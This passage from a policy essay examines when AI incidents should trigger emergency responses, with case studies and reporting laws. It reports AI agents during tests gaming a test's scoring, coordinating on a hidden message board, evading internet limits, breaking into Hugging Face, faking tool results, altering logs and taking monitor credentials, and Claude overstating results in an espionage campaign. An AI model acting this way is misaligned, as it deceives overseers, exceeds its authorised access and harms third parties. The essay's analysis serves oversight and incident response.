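The graph has one axis for severity and another for persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. But both axes use the same economic estimate, so the graph can't distinguish an incident that does little economic damage but that nobody can stop from a costly one that ends in an hour. That distinction matters a great deal to whoever decides on an emergency response. The damage is also usually unknown until the incident is over, so the degrees are better suited to classifying incidents afterwards than to triggering action.

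Their practical advice depends less on detection. They recommend limiting an AI system's access and permissions, and asking whether it needs each tool for its task. Like the locks in Davis's burglar example, these limits work even when no one knows when the danger will come.

Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) at RAND, a US research organisation, studied what happens after someone notices a problem. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, they found no clear thresholds for when an incident should set off an emergency response. They urged developers to write down how staff should escalate a concern and to practise the procedure regularly. They also warned that containment may fail if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone detects it. A year later, OpenAI had an incident that tested all of this.

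### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to attack another company. The agents were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym and were looking for ways to cheat. They were supposed to be cut off from the internet and, in most cases, from each other.

The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its accompanying technical report describe signs that began two months earlier. On 12 May an agent left a note for other agents on an internal software service, which the agents gradually turned into a message board.

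| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The information did not lead to an effective response |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test and the message board | Let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that agents had gained administrator access to the service | Took it offline, repaired it and resumed testing on 7 July |
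| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an unknown AI agent | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI | Began stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials matched those in Hugging Face's investigation | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test entirely |
| 23–25 July | Investigators had identified the main model involved | Shut the model down |

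The first alert in the table came 14 days before the attack, so lead time was not the main problem. A person could have stopped the test in minutes, but OpenAI took 22 days from that alert to begin stopping it. OpenAI discovered that its own agents were involved nine days after the attack began, and made this public on 21 July.

The decision of 27 June resembles the Israeli analysts' mistake in 1973. The analysts explained Egyptian troop movements as an exercise. OpenAI's staff had an equally convenient explanation, because a hacking test is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The repair on 5 July addressed the damaged service but not the agents' behaviour. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back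 on the internet by 8 July.

The Institute for Security and Technology's scale would have been little help on 27 June. The signs had appeared in a controlled test, which matches level 1, "low". By late July the same case had three indicators, attempts at concealment and real harm, which fitted level 4, but OpenAI could still shut the model down, which suggests level 3. Tests rank as safer than real use on the scale, but these agents had far fewer safeguards than the public versions of OpenAI's models. OpenAI later found that its usual ChatGPT settings made an agent more than 100 times less likely to attack computer infrastructure during the test.

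One possible indicator was that an agent was working on a task no OpenAI model had solved. Before the incident, there were 198 such tasks among ExploitGym's 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI found this pattern afterwards, but it could have known beforehand which tasks were unsolved. Limiting the time that agents spend on such tasks, or watching those runs more closely, would require very few resources.

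### What the independent investigation found

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published their own investigation on 26 August. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used the message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's scoring worked so they could trick it.

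More than 50 agents had posted on the board within a few hours of the first message. A rule that sends concerns to a weekly meeting would be too slow. But the attack was still three days away, so a trigger that required staff to respond the same day could have prevented it.

The investigators also found agents trying to make the records of their runs look legitimate. Over 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool results, although the fakes the investigators saw were trials and easy to recognise. Agents altered some activity logs but, as far as the investigators could tell, not the original source of the transcripts. This is a good reason to store monitoring records where the system under test can't reach them. According to Axios, the agents also obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

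Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI found that some had refused to take part, so it would be a mistake to read all of this as a plan to escape human control. But a trigger doesn't have to depend on what an agent wants. The alerts of 27 June and 19 July both came from unusual activity on OpenAI's systems, which was enough to justify a pause.

METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour. Almost all of their data came from 7 to 13 July. They didn't examine OpenAI's safeguards or how it handled the incident, so the account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI's own report, which is fairly critical of the company.

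### A rule for pausing within 30 minutes

OpenAI has since introduced a process that is much closer to a real trigger. Automated monitors read the models' written reasoning and alert researchers and security staff when a model does something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

In June, the test continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Under the new rule, an unexplained alert is enough to pause a test, so the burden of proof falls on those who want to continue. Similarly, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out a danger.

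The cost-loss rule supports this. Suppose, with invented figures, that pausing a test for a day costs $50,000 and prevents 80% of the harm from a break-in that would cost $5 million. The threshold is then

$50,000 / (0.8 × $5,000,000) = 1.25%.

Staff should let the test continue only if they are almost 99% sure that nothing is wrong, and few people could be that sure about an unexplained alert after half an hour.

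The rule still depends on which alerts count as "most severe". In June, staff correctly identified what was happening but underestimated its importance and let the test continue. Someone who made the same misjudgement could give a similar alert a lower rating. OpenAI could guard against this by listing signs, such as unauthorised internet access, that always count as most severe.

The monitors also have to be running. Before July, OpenAI used them on many training runs, but not on the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring knowing what had happened. It eventually wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. This would save the 30 minutes, but every false alarm would stop work before a person had checked it.

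### The Medicare portal and the run of 20 September

Detection was much slower when an AI agent gained access to the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. The access was not discovered until August, and the Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened.

These two delays have different remedies. Better monitoring could have shortened the first, which lasted at least six weeks. The second, of between 10 and 40 days, came after the access was discovered, and legal reporting deadlines are meant to shorten this kind of delay. A government can't check its records for damage or warn the people affected until someone tells it. An early notice giving only the date and the name of the portal would have been enough for the Australian authorities to start looking.

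OpenAI responded much faster in September. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that on 20 September an agent in a training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. By 25 September it had announced a pause in all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models, and said it would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

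On this account, OpenAI responded more broadly to the new incident than to the Hugging Face attack, which was much larger. That would be reasonable if OpenAI saw the incident as evidence that its repairs had not worked. OpenAI did not order a similar pause in July, when agents found a way back onto the internet after a similar repair. However, the cause of the September pause is uncertain. The Associated Press linked it to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

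### Do such incidents change behaviour?

OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot". Some researchers who want to halt the development of superintelligent AI doubt that such warnings will bring an adequate response. They argue that to bring one, an incident has to come early enough, make a strong impression and surprise people. It also has to be clearly caused by AI and lead people to demand restraint instead of more AI for defence. Many plausible incidents would not meet all of these conditions. For example, a pandemic that someone created with AI might look natural, and governments did surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic even after COVID-19.

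The Hugging Face attack meets several of these conditions. It happened over a single weekend, and OpenAI described it as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. The cause became clear unusually quickly because the developer admitted responsibility. But the attack had little effect on the general public. OpenAI also concluded what the sceptics had predicted, recommending greater use of AI for defence alongside tighter controls on its own models.

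OpenAI then paused one type of training, in which models earn rewards for completing tasks, on models it intended to release. The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, but the company's largest planned run of this type stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, which had found that its own models had broken into real organisations during tests, halted its external cyber tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks. In late September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra before it harmed anyone, because in internal tests it did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

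These pauses are evidence against the claim that warnings change nothing, but they don't show how much the Hugging Face attack contributed to them, because OpenAI was also worried about the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing six weeks after admitting responsibility for the attack. The pauses were voluntary, and the companies decided when to end them. They are plainly inadequate for someone who wants a permanent halt, but a designer of triggers can ask a more modest question: whether staff stop the next run sooner. The September response suggests that OpenAI's staff did, but one case isn't enough to be confident.

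METR had already documented dozens of similar incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR asked companies to keep systematic records and to investigate the most serious incidents, ideally with independent researchers. Such records would show how often the early signs seen at OpenAI also appear in runs that end harmlessly, which nobody outside the companies can currently estimate.

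## Acting before it is known who is responsible

OpenAI could stop its own agents once it understood what they were doing, but the victim of an attack often can't tell whether a criminal, a government or a runaway AI system is behind it. Hugging Face disclosed its break-in before it knew whose AI agent was responsible, and the disclosure later helped OpenAI recognise its own agents' work. If Hugging Face had delayed disclosure until it knew who was responsible, finding out might have taken much longer.

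### Sorting actions by the attribution they need

Some protective actions work equally well whoever is responsible, while others are harmful if they fall on the wrong party.

| Attribution needed | Examples | If the suspect is the wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| None | Fixing a software flaw, suspending an account, isolating a computer, warning possible victims | The action works just as well |
| Some | Telling a government that its nationals may be involved, or asking it for records | Some offence and wasted effort |
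| Much | Sanctions, sabotage, force | Harm to an innocent party, and possibly a war |

The earlier formula for mistaken actions, F/(F + eL), gives each row a threshold for the probability that the suspect is the right one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a private request to a foreign government averts $10 million of harm if its nationals are involved and costs $1 million in goodwill if they are not. The request is worth making if the probability that they are involved is above 1/11, or about 9%. If sanctions avert $1 billion of harm when they hit the right country and do $4 billion of damage when they hit the wrong one, the threshold is 80%. A software fix averts the same loss whoever is attacking, so the calculation doesn't depend on the suspect's identity.

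An action that doesn't depend on knowing who is responsible can still be expensive, and it may make it harder to find out who is. Wiping an infected computer destroys evidence, and banning an account alerts the person using it. A rule for the top row should therefore require staff to copy the records first.

Companies already ban accounts when they are unsure who is responsible. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) reports that the company banned two clusters of accounts "likely originating from China". Such an uncertain attribution would be a weak basis for sanctions, but OpenAI based the bans on what the accounts had done.

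### GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity that turned out to be the espionage campaign it later named GTG-1002. The attackers were using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They succeeded in a few cases. They had told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security firm testing its clients' defences, and had split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in for four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

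Over the next ten days, Anthropic traced the extent of the operation. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. On 13 November it said publicly that it had "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. It didn't say when it had reached that judgement, but the bans and the notices to victims didn't depend on it. Those steps would have been just as useful if the attackers had been criminals from another country, whereas a sanction against China would have been a mistake.

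Security researchers quickly criticised the report. Kevin Beaumont, a British specialist, objected that it contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as network addresses and file signatures that other defenders can search for. Critics also wanted to see the evidence for blaming China, and some doubted that Claude had worked with so little help. Anthropic had admitted that Claude often exaggerated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work.

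The request for traces was the most practical of these criticisms, because a bank can search its network for the attackers' software without knowing who they work for. Anthropic published its attribution, which few readers could use, but left out the technical details that would have helped other possible victims. It may have shared those details privately, and publishing them would also have shown the attackers what investigators had noticed. The evidence for blaming China matters more to a government deciding whether to retaliate, and "high confidence" from a single company, with nothing that outsiders can check, is a weak basis for that decision.

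### Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations

Public health has an international trigger that doesn't depend on attribution. The International Health Regulations, which bind 196 countries, require a government to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of certain events within 24 hours of assessing them. Annex 2 of the regulations sets out four questions for deciding which events qualify:

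1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

Two "yes" answers are enough to require notification. Governments must always report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS or human influenza of a new subtype. For another group of diseases, including cholera, Ebola and yellow fever, officials must always work through the questions.

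Suppose a hospital admits eight people with severe pneumonia that no test can explain. The impact is serious and the illness is unusual, so the government has to notify WHO. It does not first have to establish whether the cause was an animal, a laboratory accident or an attack. The regulations define disease "irrespective of origin or source", and Annex 2 lists an unknown cause as an example of what makes an event unusual, so uncertainty about the cause is a reason to report. In 2001, by contrast, FBI headquarters treated each gap in the evidence about Moussaoui as a reason to hold back.

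The threshold can be this low because notification does not commit anyone to an emergency response. WHO's Director-General decides separately whether an event is an international emergency, after hearing from a committee of experts. A false alarm at the notification stage mostly just takes up some of officials' time.

But governments sometimes have good reason to keep quiet. When South Africa reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, other countries began banning flights from the region within days. The regulations partly compensate for this silence by letting WHO use unofficial reports and ask a government to confirm them. WHO's office in China learned of the pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from a notice on the city health commission's website. WHO asked the Chinese authorities for information the next day and received it on 3 January.

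### What an AI version would need

Annex 2 would need only modest changes to cover AI incidents. Officials could ask whether the harm is or could be serious, whether the event is unusual, whether it could spread to other countries or other companies' systems, and, in place of the question about trade, whether another government might mistake it for an attack. This rule would have required notification of the AI agent's access to Australia's Medicare portal in June 2026, even before anyone knew whether it had damaged any records. The access was unusual, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* attributes it to OpenAI's agents, so it had crossed a border. Officials still could not have given notice until someone discovered the access in August.

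Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose a longer test with eight criteria. Like Annex 2, it lists a few events that governments escalate at once, without waiting for confirmed harm. These are AI assistance with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of a model's weights, and a developer's loss of control over a model. For other events, officials rate the harm on a five-level scale and consider whether containing it requires several countries. An incident below the severity threshold can still qualify if it caused irreversible harm abroad, or if it was a near miss that revealed a danger to other developers.

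The list of automatic cases exists because the developer who first notices a stolen model usually can't see what the thieves do with it. If reporting required confirmed harm, that developer would have nothing to report until it was too late. Gomez and Machado found this weakness when they compared their criteria with two existing AI laws. They also found that rules written for single incidents can miss harm that builds up over many small ones, such as large-scale manipulation.

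Their test begins with two steps that Annex 2 doesn't have. Officials first check that AI was a cause of the incident, and then exclude military uses. The check on cause could bring back the problem that Annex 2 avoids, because a government hit by an unexplained cyberattack may not know in the early days, when help from abroad would be most valuable, whether an AI system was involved. Requiring only a reasonable suspicion that AI played a part would be safer. Excluding military uses may make the rule easier for governments to accept, but it also removes some of the incidents most likely to start a war.

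The rest of Annex 2 depends on institutions. Every country has an office that WHO can reach at any hour, and WHO has staff to assess what comes in. No organization does this for AI incidents. A new one couldn't rely on developers alone, because some state-run influence campaigns that Gomez and Machado examined left no signal in any developer's systems. Intelligence services and journalists uncovered them. Officials would also need a working definition of loss of control, and experts don't yet agree on one, as the attempts by Apollo and the Institute for Security and Technology show.

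### RAND's exercise on an attack of unknown origin

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND held in 2025, in which participants played senior US officials advising the president. In the scenario, a cyberattack had taken over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar attacks were happening around the world, and nobody knew who was behind them. In the second half, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

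The participants' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and those responses conflicted. If China had attacked, they would consider it an act of war and want to move forces to deter China from acting elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they would want an international coalition that included China. If an AI system was acting alone, they would need China's help within days to lock down networks. Mobilising against China while working closely with it would be very hard.

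Participants therefore looked for "no-regret" actions that made sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and preparing to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The term "no-regret" is a little optimistic, since cutting off a data centre disrupts everyone who relies on it. But these actions do keep other options open, whereas a president who sent the fleet to the Taiwan Strait in the first week would have had trouble asking for China's help a week later.

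However, participants in the exercise who were unsure whether more attacks were coming favoured more aggressive responses, even though they still didn't know whom to respond to. They also doubted that the government could shut down particular systems, because they didn't know which were vulnerable and the government would need help from the companies that ran them. A country that wants to take actions in a crisis that don't depend on knowing who is responsible has to prepare them beforehand, much as the agencies with a "playbook" had done before the summer of 2001.

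About a third of the 50 participants were current or former officials, and the rest were mostly analysts. Role-play is weak evidence of what a real president would do, and RAND had written the scenario to explore loss of control. But the conflict between fighting China and cooperating with it doesn't depend on who took part.

### Imminence and attribution in the law of self-defence

International law sets a high standard for using force, which is at the bottom of the table. The UN Charter lets a state defend itself "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments believe that a state may also act shortly before an attack, and they usually cite the *Caroline* affair. In 1837, British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The US Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, replied that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that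 was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

Read literally, this requires almost complete tactical warning. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a looser test that also considers how likely the attack is, how large it would be, and whether the state will have another chance to stop it. Under his test, an attack can be imminent even if nobody knows where it will happen or exactly what form it will take, as long as there is a reasonable and objective basis for expecting it. The British government adopted this view in 2017. Bethlehem's test resembles OpenAI's later change to its rule on police referrals, which kept the word "imminent" but dropped the requirement for a target or date.

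The looser test is dangerous when the action is war. In 2002 the US government argued for acting against threats even when the time and place of an attack were uncertain. The next year it invaded Iraq, which turned out not to have the weapons stockpiles the US government had described.

The law also requires strong proof of who is responsible. The United States destroyed Iranian oil platforms in 1987 and 1988 after a missile hit one ship and a mine damaged another. In 2003, the International Court of Justice rejected the US claim of self-defence, partly because the United States had not proved that Iran was behind the attacks. The court called the evidence about the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". An AI-enabled attack routed through stolen accounts in several countries would often be harder to trace than a naval mine.

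These standards developed to restrain governments from killing people by mistake, so they are a poor model for software fixes or warnings to hospitals.

### A specific report that was false

A requirement for specific evidence doesn't protect against evidence that is specific and wrong. In spring 2026, during the US war with Iran, a false report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, according to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The military planned to intercept the ship. The CNN article relies on unnamed sources, and other outlets' versions repeat its account.

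Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* adds that an analyst at a special operations command in Hawaii had asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined secret intercepts with public information and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, which officials treated like any other. Four sources described the planned interception, and two of them said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely, discovered the error and called it off. CNN couldn't establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used.

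The Pentagon neither confirmed nor denied the story. It told The Daily Beast that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports and that it was committed to rigorously verifying all intelligence (*Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*).

If the account is accurate, the report met every test of a specific warning, because it named a ship and a cargo and implied a culprit. In the terms of the cost-loss rule, officials gave it a far higher likelihood ratio than it deserved, because the standard format hid how the analyst had produced it. Since a chatbot's summary of two sources isn't a third source, a rule for actions that need much attribution should require someone to trace each piece of evidence to its origin and find a second source that doesn't depend on the first. This takes time, but a navy can usually follow a cargo ship while analysts check.

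### Deterrence by sabotage

Some proposals would have governments use force or sabotage against AI projects before any attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that the prospect of sabotage by rivals already deters states from dangerous bids for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals might first covertly spoil a project's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on its data centres, and finally bomb them.

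Hendrycks and his co-authors suggested making the arrangement more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres away from cities and allowing inspections. The arrangement is attractive mainly because it requires no treaty or trust, only that each side believes the other is able and willing to wreck its project.

Each side also has to know when the other has crossed the line. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, objected in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that this is much harder than watching missile silos. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the image doesn't show whether the chips inside are training an ordinary chatbot or a dangerous system, and a better training method may leave no visible sign. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised many observers in January 2025 with a model that came close to the best American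 ones.

The cost-loss rule makes the objection more serious. Suppose a mistaken strike would cost $500 billion, and a correct one would avert a loss of $50 trillion. The threshold is then 0.5/(0.5 + 50), or about 1%. A government that accepted those figures would strike even with a 99% chance that the project was harmless. If it waited for near certainty, the rival might already have a system strong enough to protect itself. But early sabotage could start the war it was meant to prevent.

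Defenders can reply that spies inside AI companies would see far more than satellites, and that a rival could begin with small acts of sabotage and wait for the response. But small acts are also hard to attribute, because the owners of a failing data centre may not know whether the cause is a fault, a criminal or a foreign government. If they think it is a fault, the sabotage deters nobody. They may also mistake an accident caused by their rival's runaway AI agents for sabotage, and retaliate.

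### The US–China AI incident channel

A direct line between governments could help clear up such a mistake. After Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, both governments announced that they would set one up. The White House called it a channel for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while China's State Council called it a channel for "AI incidents" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The White House maintained that the leaders had agreed on the American term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

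Progress since then has been slow. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries were still establishing the channel, which would let either side promptly warn the other of a serious incident (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough, so the channel still appears to be a plan.

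The investor Stephen Wu told AFP that the real questions were whether the agreed text defines an "incident" and who sits at each end. A list like Annex 2's would answer the first. Without such a list, an official who learns that American agents may be inside a Chinese network has to decide alone whether to admit it. The Straits Times also described a harder problem, raised by the researcher Christopher LaRoche. If AI agents from one country got into the other's sensitive infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that the intrusion wasn't a deliberate attack.

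A promise would not be very convincing, because an attacker would say the same thing. A government could be more convincing by stopping the agents, handing over any credentials they had stolen and explaining how to find the remaining ones, because an attacker that did this would lose its access. The message could be sent before anyone knew whose agents they were, as a request for both sides to check their own systems.

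The channel also has to stay open when relations are bad. China suspended a military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but used it little afterwards, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. A separate military working group on crisis communication first met on 2 and 3 November 2026. Regular test messages about minor incidents would show whether anyone answers and give officials some practice before a message arrives that could be mistaken for an excuse.

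## Writing triggers into reporting laws and emergency plans

A government can't warn another country about an AI incident it doesn't know about. The developer usually has the records, but may prefer to keep quiet. Several laws now require developers to report serious incidents, though usually only after someone has been harmed.

### What sets off a duty to report

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it defines four kinds of "critical safety incident":

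- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a catastrophe, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of property damage from a single incident, in which a model helps create a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evades control;
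- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

Only the deception category applies before anyone is harmed. If thieves copied a model's weights, this law would not require the developer to report the theft until it led to a death or injury, which the developer might never hear about.

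Developers have 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Because the 24-hour rule covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, someone must be harmed before a danger to other people triggers it, except in cases of deception.

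The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in force from January 2027, uses the same four categories of incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report, starting when they know enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This lowers the standard of proof, but because the categories are the same, a company that strongly suspects a theft of its weights still has nothing to report unless it also has reason to believe that someone was hurt.

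New York nearly had a broader rule. The New York State Assembly's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), as passed by the legislature in June 2025, would have required developers to report stolen weights, failed controls, unauthorised use and autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, if the event gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The governor signed the act in December but negotiated changes with lawmakers, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* (2026) reports that she signed the final version on 27 March 2026. That version replaced the risk-based list with California's definition and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. Companies now have one definition to follow in both states,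 but it leaves out most early warnings.

In the European Union, Article 73 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Providers must tell national authorities about deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights. A reasonable likelihood that their system was the cause is enough to require a report.

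Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that the most capable general-purpose models come under separate rules. Their developers can meet these rules by signing the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), signatories must report if a model caused, or is "reasonably suspected" to have caused, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Zhang and colleagues give the deadline as two days if the disruption is also irreversible, and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches. A breach is visible on the developer's own systems, so the developer can report it without knowing how anything stolen was used. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), updates follow every four weeks, with a final report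 within 60 days after the problem is resolved.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does it wait for harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is at imminent risk | Yes, except for deception |
| New York, RAISE Act | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if life is at imminent risk | Yes, except for deception, but reasonable belief is enough |
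| EU AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities | 2 to 15 days | Mostly, but a likely causal link is enough |
| EU Code of Practice | The EU's AI Office | 2 to 15 days | Mostly, but breaches count and a suspected cause is enough |

The European rules can therefore require a report when the cause is uncertain, and New York's law can require one when it is uncertain whether an incident has happened. None of them imposes a general duty to report that harm has become more likely. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies one less reason to wait for proof.

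The wording would matter in a case like the Hugging Face attack. Published accounts mention no deaths or injuries and no damage close to $1 billion, so only California's deception category could apply. The agents altered some logs, but lawyers could argue over whether this was meant to deceive OpenAI and whether it showed a greater risk of catastrophe. New York's original list would have fit better, because OpenAI's controls had plainly failed.

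### Ten incidents, eight criteria

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, checked whether reporting criteria would catch the incidents they are meant to catch. They used an eight-part test for deciding when an incident needs an international response, of the kind that Gomez and Machado proposed. Officials work through these questions in order:

1. Was AI a cause, and how confident are officials of that?
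2. Does an existing legal exclusion apply, such as one for military uses?
3. Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did a developer lose control of a model? If so, officials escalate at once.
4. Does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones? If so, officials assess them together.
5. Has a recognised type of harm occurred, and is it at level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale?
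6. Does containing the incident require several countries to work together?
7. Has it done permanent damage in one country that affects others?
8. Was it a near miss that revealed a weakness elsewhere?

"Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is needed. Five of the ten incidents were classified as "escalate", two as "alert" and three as "discard".

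| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| The GTG-1002 espionage campaign, which used Claude Code | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok making sexualised images of people without consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users, with reported deaths | Escalate |
| AI-written fake news funded by Russian military intelligence | Escalate |
| More than 280 websites that planted Russian propaganda in chatbots' training data | Escalate |
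| An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| An AI coding agent that publicly targeted a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| An alleged plot in India to use ricin, a poison | Discard |
| Israeli military software that reportedly chose targets | Discard |
| OpenAI's failure to report the Tumbler Ridge attacker | Discard |

The test worked well for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign. It worked less well for harm that built up from many small events. The Grok images and the psychological harm each scored level 3 in several categories but did not reach level 4 in any, and the test did not combine scores across categories. Gomez and colleagues still recorded both as "escalate", after treating each as a group of related incidents. Someone who applied the scale more literally could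 have reached a different result.

The stress test can help show how a rule might fail, but its ten incidents were chosen to cover a range of dangers, so they can't show how often these criteria would fail in practice. The researchers also chose the cases, designed the test and judged the outcomes themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might decide differently, and recommend exercises with a wider group of people.

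### Why it discarded the ricin plot and Tumbler Ridge

Both cases failed on the question about cause. In the ricin case, Indian authorities stopped the alleged plot, but nobody had confirmed that AI played a part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Help with a chemical or biological weapon would have led to immediate escalation under the third question, but officials never reached that question. A test that required only a reasonable suspicion of AI involvement might have kept the case open.

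Gomez and colleagues discarded Tumbler Ridge because they saw ChatGPT as a possible way to detect the attacker, not as a cause of the attack. That is debatable, since ChatGPT reportedly suggested how she could avoid detection. But by discarding it, they meant only that other countries had no need to respond, which is reasonable for an attack in one town. The more serious problem is that a rule about incidents caused by AI doesn't cover a company that failed to pass on a warning. Lawmakers need to create a separate duty to report dangerous users.

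### Four ways that rules miss incidents

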